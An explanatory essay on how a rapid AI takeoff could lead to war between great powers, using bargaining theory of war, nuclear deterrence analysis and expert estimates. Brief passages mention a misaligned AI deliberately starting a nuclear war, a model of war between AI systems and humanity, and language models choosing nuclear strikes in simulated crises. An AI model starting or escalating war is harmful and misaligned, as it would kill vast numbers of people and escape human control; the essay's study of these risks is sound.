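# Educating decision-makers and building commitments to reduce the risk of great-power war during an AI takeoff

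## How an AI takeoff could lead to war, and where education and commitments come in

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI automates much of scientific and technical research, so that technology, including military technology, advances far faster than before. Great powers are the states able to contest the world balance of power, currently mainly the United States, China and Russia. All three have nuclear weapons, and second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate in kind after a nuclear attack, helps deter them from using these weapons on one another. A takeoff could disrupt the peace between them. One state might pull so far ahead that a rival would rather go to war now than be weak later. Leaders might also misjudge a situation that keeps changing and start a war that a deal could have prevented.

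Nobody knows whether a takeoff will happen or how fast it would go. It would most likely start with the automation of AI research itself, where much has already changed. AI systems wrote a few per cent of the approved code at the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent by May 2026, according to company figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. If AI systems took over the research entirely, the historical data that Chan and colleagues use suggest that AI progress could speed up tenfold within about eighteen months, provided nothing else held it back. Many things might, though. Experiments need computing power, for example, and training a large model can take three months or more. Weapons would probably still lag behind AI, because they need physical tests, special materials and supply chains.

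*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that experts with similar training and the same data reached very different conclusions about timing and risk. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a similar division among AI researchers.

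### Two ways for peace to fail

The proposal to reduce this danger through education and commitments comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's June 2024 essay, *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. The essay starts from mutually assured destruction, the idea that starting a nuclear war is in nobody's interest as long as each side can destroy the other in reply. Rapid change could disturb this balance and either raise or lower the risk of war. Without a closer look, a tenfold fall seems about as likely as a tenfold rise, but the rise would add more risk than the fall would remove. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 0.5 per cent (an illustrative figure), a tenfold fall would remove 0.45 percentage points, while a tenfold rise would add 4.5.

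Cotton-Barratt then separates two dangers. The first, fundamental instability, is when no peaceful arrangement is in everyone's interest to maintain. For example, new weapons might destroy second-strike capabilities (whether AI could do that is disputed), or one state might be about to outmatch the rest of the world and have no convincing way to promise that it will leave the others their independence. The second, failure to navigate, is when war happens even though a peaceful arrangement acceptable to all sides existed, because leaders did not find it or trust it. They may hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair, or the only arrangement that would last may be too complicated and unprecedented for them to work out in time.

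Failure to navigate looks easier to reduce, because a peaceful arrangement is already available and other people can help leaders find it. For education, Cotton-Barratt recommends producing and spreading good analysis of the strategic situation, and encouraging people to see the takeoff as a challenge shared by all countries. The proposal also calls for working out commitments early on how to share AI's power as well as its material benefits, since many people and institutions want power for its own sake. Cotton-Barratt also hopes for AI tools that could inspect arms or help negotiate, but expects the danger to arrive before anyone trusts such tools enough. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown of AI would help too, if anyone could find a way to achieve it.

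Cotton-Barratt does not claim much confidence in the essay's specific remedies or in any estimate of the risk, but argues more firmly that war deserves much more attention than it now gets relative to the better-known danger of misaligned AI. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

### Why states fight when war is wasteful

The essay rests on a theory of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asks why states fight when they could have agreed beforehand to the division they end up with and kept what the war destroyed. A proper explanation has to show what prevented that deal. It isn't enough to say that nothing stops states from fighting, or that each side expected to gain.

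In an example modelled on one of Fearon's, states A and B split a prize worth 100 evenly. War now is a coin toss for the whole prize and costs each side 10, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to A, and the same to B. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 therefore leaves both better off than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and the present split is in the middle of it. In general, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, the range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves a wider range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

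Now suppose that B will soon be overwhelmingly strong. B could then take the whole prize and A could not stop it, so A expects 0 from waiting. Fighting now is worth 40, so A attacks. This is a preventive attack, made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to forestall an imminent attack. The war also hurts B, whose expected payoff falls from 50 to 40. Any binding promise that gave A between 40 and 60 would leave both better off than war would.

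The hard part is making B's promise binding. Once B is strong enough to take everything, it will have a strong reason to break the promise, and A can foresee this. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would leave both sides better off fails because one side will later have reason to break it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes a rising state that would like to offer a guarantee and a declining state that would like to accept it, though both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

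This argument holds even if A and B know each other's strength and motives perfectly, neither hates the other, and A does not fear a later invasion. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger, in which it gives way on one issue after another without a fight.

German policy in 1914 partly fits this pattern. German leaders saw Russian military power growing and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have gained by promising restraint there, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In Fearon's account, fear of Russian growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, but it was only one of the war's causes.

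A takeoff would make the commitment problem worse than it was in 1914. Cotton-Barratt points out that states keep most of their promises because they expect to deal with each other again and can punish a cheat next time. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all rivals indefinitely, would not have to fear that punishment. Delaney concludes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that, by definition, no outside power could hold such a state to agreements it made before gaining the advantage. Some of Delaney's readers doubted that governments would believe in such an advantage, or that AI could deliver one. But rivals would fear it if they thought it likely enough, even if AI could not deliver it.

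### What speed adds

B's one obvious way out is to compensate A now, while A is still strong, for what B will take later, but whether that works depends on time.

Suppose the prize of 100 arrives as income over several years. If half of it arrives before B becomes dominant, B can hand all of that half to A. A then gets 50, more than the 40 it would expect from war, so peace holds even if B takes everything afterwards. If only a tenth arrives before then, B can hand over at most 10, and A fights. The shift in power is equally large in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from how much B can hand over before the shift.

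Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this reasoning into a general condition. Write M_A(t) and M_B(t) for what each side can secure for itself by fighting at time t, V for the value of everything there is to share from then on, and δ for the weight, at most 1, that the states give to the next period. If B is the rising state, bargaining breaks down when

δM_B(t+1) − M_B(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

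The left side is the shift in power from one period to the next, and the right side is the surplus that peace offers over fighting. In the example with no time to pay, and with δ set to 1, B's position rises from 40 to 100, a shift of 60, while peace saves only the 20 that war would cost the two sides together. If half the income is still to come before the shift, B's later position is worth only the remaining 50, so the shift is 10 and the states can settle. The condition doesn't depend on secrets or mistakes, so leaders with full information would still fight when it holds.

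The condition also shows that commitments could help prevent war by making B's promised payments after the shift believable, or by shrinking the shift itself. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, and that European powers sometimes did this in the age of balance-of-power politics by allowing rivals "compensation" for their own territorial gains. Cotton-Barratt's proposal to share AI's power would also shrink the shift. If A held enough of the new technology to expect 45 after the takeoff, it would have no reason to attack.

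Making war more destructive has the same effect. Suppose each side loses 60 from war instead of 10. Fighting is now worth 50 − 60 = −10 to A, so A does not attack even when it expects nothing from waiting. Nuclear war between great powers looks much more like this case than the earlier one, which is the simplest reason to doubt that a takeoff would lead to one. However, the result depends on scoring "nothing" as 0. A government that regards subjection as close to national death might score it at −50, and would then prefer war at −10. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, take seriously the possibility that a state could accept the risk of nuclear escalation to avoid a threat to its survival.

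Patell and Guest also give a reason to be more hopeful than the simple example suggests. Real governments would not be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that their rival is about to get one, or that the rival would use it to crush them. In the example of the less destructive war, where attacking is worth 40 to A, suppose A thinks there is a probability q that it will end up with nothing if it waits, and otherwise expects to keep its 50. Waiting is then worth 50 × (1 − q), so A attacks only if q is above one fifth. Lowering A's estimate from 25 per cent to 15 per cent would be enough to keep the peace. A promise can therefore prevent war without being a fully credible commitment, meaning one that the other side believes will be kept.

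Powell's analysis blurs Cotton-Barratt's line between the two dangers. Since war is costly, there is always some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting, so fundamental instability must mean that no such deal would hold. Whether a deal would hold depends partly on which promises states can make binding, and people can work on that in advance. Preparation could therefore turn a fundamentally unstable takeoff into one that is merely hard to navigate. Commitments can help with both dangers, while analysis helps mostly when a takeoff is hard to navigate, because it can show leaders a deal that would hold but cannot make a promise binding.

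### Secrets, first strikes and indivisible prizes

Commitment problems are one of Fearon's three explanations for war between rational states, and private information is another. If A and B each believe they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and war costs each of them 10, war looks worth 80 − 10 = 70 to both, and no split of 100 gives both of them 70. At these costs, the bargaining range disappears as soon as each side puts its chances above 60 per cent.

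Each state has reason to misrepresent what it knows, which prevents the two from settling their disagreement by sharing information. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it to preserve the advantage of surprise. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew far more about both armies, and if it could have convinced the Russians of its chances, they might have offered better terms. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing the war plan as proof would have ruined the plan. In Fearon's model, costless statements do not change the risk of war. When states do manage to convince each other, they do it through costly signals, which are actions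 whose cost reveals something about a state's intentions or changes its incentives. Mobilising troops is one such signal, but it can also cause the war it was meant to prevent.

A takeoff would give rival states more secrets to keep from each other. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are unreliable, so Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think two sides could go to war each believing it had a good chance of winning. Delaney observes that satellites can show how many data centres a rival has but not what runs inside them, and that a rival's AI is even harder to judge when companies keep their best models to themselves. Cotton-Barratt adds that a state with a secret technological lead may be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without giving its enemies the chance to learn and respond.

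First-strike advantages can make war more likely even when neither side has a secret. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the example, if whoever attacks first wins 80 per cent of the time, attacking is worth 70 to either side, so no split will satisfy both. The loss of second-strike capability could create this situation. Cotton-Barratt notes that a state which expects such weapons could be tempted to attack before anyone has built them. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have historically been large enough to rule out every split, since the leaders of 1914 believed strongly in striking first yet had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. Smaller advantages still narrow the bargaining range, which makes it easier for other causes to lead to war.

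Fearon's last explanation is that the prize may be indivisible, like a throne claimed by two princes. Fearon thinks this rarely matters much, because states can link one issue to another or pay each other off. Powell goes further and denies that it is a separate explanation. If each of two states would win an indivisible prize in war half the time, they could toss a coin for it and avoid the destruction of war. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to honor the result, which is again a commitment problem. Cotton-Barratt agrees that indivisible issues are seldom a main cause of war but can imagine new ones. One state might want no powerful AI anywhere while others are determined to build it, or states might quarrel over whether people should be free to create AI systems that can suffer.

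### Mistakes, private interests and pride

So far, this account has treated leaders as rational and as wanting what their countries want. Fearon set aside leaders who are irrational or whose interests differ from their countries', though he did not consider them unimportant. Cotton-Barratt includes them.

The most obvious departure is error. During a takeoff, leaders would be under severe stress and judging weapons that did not exist a year earlier, with no similar episode to learn from. Even if each step of their reasoning looked sound, they could wrongly conclude that they were in state A's position and attack. Or they could decide that the other side had become so erratic that only force would contain it. Many leaders would recoil from starting a nuclear war, which helps, though Cotton-Barratt hesitates to rely on it. One of Fearon's remarks suggests that error may matter more than secrecy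 even in ordinary crises. Rational leaders who meet an unexpectedly firm opponent should infer that it may be stronger than they had thought, and lower their estimate of their own chances of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case in which the diplomatic record shows leaders doing this. That is encouraging for efforts to educate decision-makers, because analysis can correct mistakes in reasoning but cannot reveal a well-kept secret.

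Leaders may also want something different from what is good for their country. Powell shows that this can lead to war, even when both countries would gain from a settlement, if fighting improves a leader's chances of staying in power. Suppose peace is worth 50 to the country and war 40, and the leader benefits only while in office. If the leader has a 60 per cent chance of keeping office in peace and a 90 per cent chance in war, war is worth more to the leader (36) than peace (30). Cotton-Barratt is unsure whether a takeoff would make leaders' interests diverge further from their countries' but sees reasons for alarm. A dictator with powerful AI might hope to rule without other people's support, and so lose one of the main reasons for avoiding an unpopular war. In a democracy, events might move so quickly that leaders stopped expecting elections to decide their future.

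Cotton-Barratt treats national pride as a contributing factor that would not cause a war alone. A frightening period could lead people to equate what is right with their own nation's dignity and independence. An agreement would then have to flatter each state as well as benefit its people, which leaves fewer possible agreements. Giving an international body authority over AI would become especially hard, even where this would make everyone safer. In the example, pride might lead both A and B to refuse anything under 50, although war would bring each only 40. The range of possible agreements, from 40 to 60, would then shrink to a single point.

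### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that an attack would stop B's AI programme. A real attack might fail, and then A would have fought a war and still faced a stronger and now more hostile rival. The example also includes only two states, with no allies or companies, although companies currently build the most advanced AI.

The prize is also fixed at 100, but a takeoff might make it far larger. If peace turned the prize into 1,000, a tenth of it would be worth 100 to A, more than A could gain even from a war it was sure to win. A prize that large would make it easier to promise A a generous share, but the promise still wouldn't be binding. If A expects to receive none of the 1,000, it has the same reason to fight as before.

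The model also does not predict particular wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis led to war and another did not is like explaining why a coin came up heads. World politics always involves secrets and unenforceable promises, yet states usually do not fight. A takeoff could make war more likely without anyone being able to predict when it would start or what it would be over.

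Some wars would not result from failed bargaining between states. With only minutes to respond to a warning, a state might start a nuclear war by accident. A misaligned AI system might also start one deliberately, a danger that Cotton-Barratt mentions but sets aside because it works so differently. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between AI systems and humanity and finds that the familiar causes of war would be worse, since each side would struggle to measure the other's strength and power could shift suddenly. Briefing the US and Chinese governments and getting them to sign a treaty would not inform the AI systems or bind them.

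### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause of war | Remedy that addresses it | Where the remedy runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival's future dominance (commitment problem) | Commitments on sharing AI's power and benefits | The promise must still hold after power has shifted |
| First-strike advantage | Commitments to limit the weapons concerned; analysis, where leaders exaggerate the advantage | A real and very large advantage leaves no deal that would hold |
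| Private information | Commitments to allow inspection or disclosure | States keep some secrets because revealing them would weaken them; outside analysts cannot supply what governments hide |
| Indivisible issues | Commitments that link issues, compensate the loser or settle the matter by lot | The loser must accept the result |
| Error under stress | Analysis, given early enough for leaders to absorb it | Events may change faster than the analysis |
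| National pride | Shared framing; commitments that leave each state real power | Fear may strengthen pride faster than framing can soften it |
| Leaders who gain personally from war | Neither education nor commitments, for the most part | The leader may understand the situation perfectly; domestic accountability matters more |
| Accidental nuclear war | Neither | No leader has chosen war, so there is no decision to inform or bargain over |
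| War begun by misaligned AI | Neither | The attacker is not a party to any agreement between states |

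## How likely a war over AI is

A war over AI is probably unlikely, even if AI becomes as powerful as its most enthusiastic forecasters expect. Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach this conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which examines three scenarios for a preventive attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusions.

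The point about monopolies may seem surprising, because the declining state attacked in the example of states A and B. A plausible explanation is that a state with AGI would have better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act before anyone knew what AGI could do. If so, preventing war would require giving the leader a reason to hold back as well as reassuring the state that is behind.

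### What would make a government attack

Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (RAND version, quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*).

Leaders are most likely to attack if they believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever builds it first will keep these gains. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up. Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to expect some delay. New weapons take time to build, and armed forces then face thousands of decisions about how to use them.

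Two other contributors to that collection disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument seems to apply to preventive attack only if the race leaves the rivals close together. If one side ended up far ahead, the uncertainty would end, but the other side would learn that its fears were justified.

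The second variable, whether an attack would work, depends on how developers build AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects arguments on both sides (ASI is artificial superintelligence, which exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field). Computing power is currently centralised and fairly easy to sabotage, but developers could move it underground or spread training across many sites. An attack might also come too late, because once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained the systems that matter (Pimpale 2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*). Even a well-timed attack might delay the rival by just months, which helps the attacker only if it can use that time to catch up or negotiate.

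An attacker has far more to lose from some kinds of attack than from others. Delaney lists what China might do to American AI projects, from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear weapons, and thinks the likelihood falls steeply as the attacks become more extreme. Mueller, in another chapter of the collection, expects America's nuclear and conventional forces to deter large strikes, since crippling its AI industry would take more than a few attacks with low casualties. But someone launching a small cyberattack may hope that nobody will trace it, and when an attacker has almost nothing to lose, even a tiny chance of success can make the attack worthwhile.

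Sabotage is therefore much more likely than a deliberate decision to start a war. But it could lead to war if the victim responded more strongly than the attacker expected. An attack on AI facilities may look more aggressive than its planners intended because the facilities matter so much to economic and military power.

The last variable is whether leaders think they will eventually have to either fight their rival or give in to its excessive demands once it is stronger. A state that expects this has less to lose by fighting now. Chinese leaders could point to past American attempts at regime change as a reason not to trust the United States with overwhelming power. But Delaney notes that the United States might find it too costly to crush China even if it were sure to succeed, because it would lose trade and divert resources from its own growth. Commitments are most relevant to this variable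 because they concern how the stronger state would use its power.

The framework also helps explain why the absolute probability is low. In the worst case Burdette and Demelash describe, leaders believe that AGI will leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They also believe that force can prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Few leaders are likely to believe all of this about a rival with nuclear weapons.

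### Why nuclear deterrence would probably survive

How much AI could shift power between states depends largely on whether it would let a state escape nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks it would not. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Before the nuclear age, a state like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally. AI could make one state vastly richer, but a weaker state could still deter it from invading as long as the weaker state could destroy some of its cities.

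Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, where size and strength matter most. Intense conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and states care a great deal about their own survival.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Even small failures would ruin a first strike. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each launcher.

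A real strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under realistic conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. This uncertainty may protect the peace more than the odds themselves do, because leaders would have to risk their cities on an estimate that no test could confirm. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, makes the same point by asking whether a president would believe an adviser who said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

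Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed submarines, the hardest targets, in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither has detected the other. AI might find them by combining sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite images of their wakes. But states can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine from a decoy, and a network covering the whole ocean would need equipment in waters where rivals could sabotage it. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at once, since a single one could carry up to 200 warheads.

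Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on, goes further and argues that results in theoretical computer science rule out the kind of sensor fusion that a disarming strike would need. Sensor fusion means combining many readings into one picture of where things are. In a simplified version with ten objects and ten readings, there are more than 3.6 million ways to match them, and every decoy adds more. Even quantum computers might not help enough.

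Geist's argument probably doesn't prove impossibility. Computer scientists often find good approximate answers to problems that nobody can solve exactly in every case, and a better sensor can make a hard problem easier. But approximate answers are much less useful to an attacker who has to find everything.

A nearly perfect defence looks even harder to achieve. The other side could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or add more decoys. A general could also choose the route of an attack by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the route before the order went out. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that arrive by other means, such as small devices smuggled into a rival's cities or underwater drones sent from ships near its ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

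Winter-Levy and Lalwani also consider whether an attacker could disable the networks that pass on the order to retaliate. Fearon's answer is to separate these systems more strictly from outside networks. He adds that an attack on them would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He has no remedy for AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, but he considers this fanciful on the scale required.

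### How a large lead could still be dangerous

Most of these countermeasures take time. Lalwani says a fast takeoff could change the answer, and there have been periods of vulnerability before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of water to reach the open ocean. But tracking submarines was not enough for a disarming strike, because the Soviet Union had other nuclear forces. An AI-driven lead might threaten several kinds of weapon at once.

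Pimpale argues that AI could make a disarming strike feasible, because the main obstacle has been expense. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors cannot keep up. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the advantage would reverse. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders less reluctant to order one.

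Pimpale's own numbers support a more cautious conclusion. A tenfold fall in cost would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, so neither side would have the advantage. Even that fall looks optimistic, because research and administration account for roughly half to 70 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale examines. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts, where Pimpale expects large reductions but some of the work is physical. The satellites are also limited, since radar can pick up a moving submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and the lasers that might find a stationary submarine need clear weather.

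A partial advantage could still make a crisis more dangerous. Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a first strike just because their chances have improved, but each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Leaders might also have less time to think. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for checking a warning and choosing a response at about 15 to 30 minutes. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely on AI for guidance, could cut it to under ten.

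### Why expert estimates differ so much

If only one state develops superintelligence, Delaney thinks it has a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had spent some time on the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent.

The gap exists partly because Delaney counts a state that outgrows the rest of the world economically, as well as one that invents new weapons or undermines second-strike capability. The reader focuses on whether military abilities could reliably overcome nuclear retaliation. Economic dominance is easier to imagine, but if Fearon is right, it would not by itself let a state impose its will on a nuclear rival.

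They may also be assuming leads of different sizes. If automated research turns a small lead into one worth many years of ordinary progress, the leader may be able to build new weapons before anyone can counter them. But if the rival has similar AI a few months later, it can use it to design countermeasures.

The hardest disagreement to settle is about inventions that nobody can yet describe. The reader considers known possibilities, such as hacking and drone swarms, and finds a defence against each. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent methods nobody has thought of. Fearon objects that people can't discuss policy usefully if they may assume any ability the laws of physics allow. That is a good reason not to plan around imaginary weapons, but an unforeseen weapon is still possible. The detailed arguments about submarines and decoys support the reader's low figure if the lead is a few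 months, but nobody knows enough to justify a figure below 10 per cent if the lead is worth decades of research.

Neither number is the probability of war. In *Crucial Considerations*, Delaney estimates some of the later steps, assuming that the United States is ahead and China is the one that might act:

- There is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
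- If China expects this, there is about a 60 per cent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats or attacks will slow AI development in this way. Delaney does not calculate the chance that China acts and the United States does not back down, but by the same figures it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent. Much of that 17 per cent could fall well short of war, since China might use only cyberattacks and the United States might carry on with its research. The inputs are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney notes that they affect one another, because China may be less willing to act if it expects the United States to escalate. Still,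 anyone who accepts numbers like these should treat a serious confrontation as a real possibility, even if they agree with Burdette and Demelash that war is unlikely.

### What leaders believe about AI

Mueller argues that for deterrence, what leaders believe about AI matters more than what AI can do. On that view, Fearon's arguments would help only if leaders had heard and accepted them. AI Frontiers cites the precedent of 1914, when a belief, soon disproved by trench warfare, that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker helped drive the rush to war.

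Mistaken beliefs can also keep the peace, because a government that underestimates AI will see no reason to attack. For the same reason, informing leaders could raise the danger. Mueller's point therefore does not show that war is more likely than the technical arguments suggest, but it does mean that any estimate of the risk needs evidence about what officials think.

The National Security Strategy of Trump's second administration says that AI "will decide the future", according to AI Frontiers. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might produce a sudden decisive weapon (The Washington Times, 2025). In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) urged policymakers to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and also recommended talking to China about AGI. Mitre and CNAS advise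 the government and do not speak for it, but their proposals show that people close to policy take preventive action seriously enough to study it.

China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve leadership in AI, but Chinese leaders may be aiming to lead in using AI rather than in building the most advanced models. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most advanced models and China on wide adoption and on building AI into physical systems. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller thinks China might even be content to let the United States get to AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

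A publication from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, says that no major power wants to fall behind but that AI creates risks no country can manage alone. It presents China as open to international dialogue. Public statements like this may differ from private planning, and none of this evidence shows what Chinese leaders would do if they thought they were losing badly.

If Chinese leaders are sceptical about superintelligence, a preventive attack is less likely for now. But their views could change quickly after a dramatic breakthrough, and Delaney expects China's awareness to grow as AI's effects become more obvious. A sudden change of mind late in a takeoff would be especially dangerous, because leaders would have little time to check their fears or negotiate.

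The evidence on Russia is thin. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but a slogan that old is weak evidence of Russia's current plans. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a rival's AI projects, since it cannot compete in building its own. More reassuringly, Russia responded to a feared threat to its deterrent by developing a new weapon, Poseidon, rather than by attacking.

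Simulations have not shown how likely a war over AI is. AI Frontiers describes a study at King's College London in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. This is little evidence of how governments would act, because they are very unlikely to hand the decision to an AI. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. But the Irregular Warfare Center warns that the United States, China and Russia are all adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure without having agreed on what human control means in practice.

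RAND uses human players instead. Girven reports that RAND ran 52 sessions in a year, using nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that the players in each exercise face an acute crisis for the United States and discuss it with a simulated National Security Advisor. Such exercises can reveal how people reason under pressure, but they cannot show how often such crises would happen, because the designers start each exercise with one.

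Formal models have a similar limitation, since their results depend on what the modeller thinks states want. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes growing risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous technology. Leaders who see AI only as a prize would have different incentives from leaders who also see it as a threat to themselves.

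### Signs that the danger is rising or falling

The most important sign to watch is the gap between the leading American and Chinese AI systems, especially once AI does most AI research. If the gap keeps widening, there is more reason to worry about war. If Chinese developers stay close behind, whether through their own work or by stealing American models, a decisive advantage becomes less likely, and so does an attack to prevent one.

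Another sign to watch for is progress against the weapons that are hardest to destroy. Pimpale expects the United States to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, and the American Golden Dome missile defence project includes work on interceptors in space. Reliable tracking of submarines in all weathers would be much more worrying than the existence of either programme. Better decoys and quieter submarines would be reassuring.

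Some signs are ambiguous. A state that builds more nuclear weapons may be restoring its ability to retaliate, which makes a first strike against it less attractive, but it may also be showing that it is afraid. Dispersing and hardening data centres makes them more difficult to attack, but a rival might see this as preparation for a race that the rival could no longer stop. A move towards launching missiles on warning, before any bomb has landed, is more clearly a bad sign because it leaves less time to discover a false alarm.

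War would also look more likely if governments began to describe a rival's AI programme as a threat to national survival, or to plan openly for strikes on data centres. Talk of winning an AI race is less worrying, because it is already common and does not imply a willingness to fight. Regular talks about AGI between Washington and Beijing would be a modest reason for optimism.

If one great power were confirmed to have sabotaged another's AI projects, the attack and particularly the victim's response would be strong evidence about the risk of war. Restraint on both sides would suggest that such attacks can stay limited. The risk also depends on disputes unrelated to AI. Mueller points out that AI facilities could become targets in a war over Taiwan, and Delaney thinks attacks on them would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. A worsening crisis over Taiwan should therefore raise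 the estimated risk even if AI progress slows.

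## What reducing the risk of nuclear war is worth

Preventing even an unlikely war can be worth a lot of effort if the war would kill enough people. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt argues that nuclear war would be so bad that a modest effort to prevent it may do a great deal of good. Testing this means estimating how many people a war would kill, how likely it is and, hardest of all, how much the work would change the odds.

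### How many people a nuclear war could kill

The highest widely quoted estimate is that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, most of them through famine. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of threats to humanity, contrasts this estimate with models that predict less soot and milder effects.

The model behind the 5 billion figure assumes that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each explode in the United States, Russia, China and four American allies. The explosions kill 360 million people. Burning cities then send 150 million tonnes of soot so high that rain cannot wash it out, and it blocks sunlight for years, an effect called nuclear winter. Three or four years after the war, the main crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories. In a much smaller war, where 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each explode in India and Pakistan, 27 million people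 die at once and 255 million have no food by the end of the second year.

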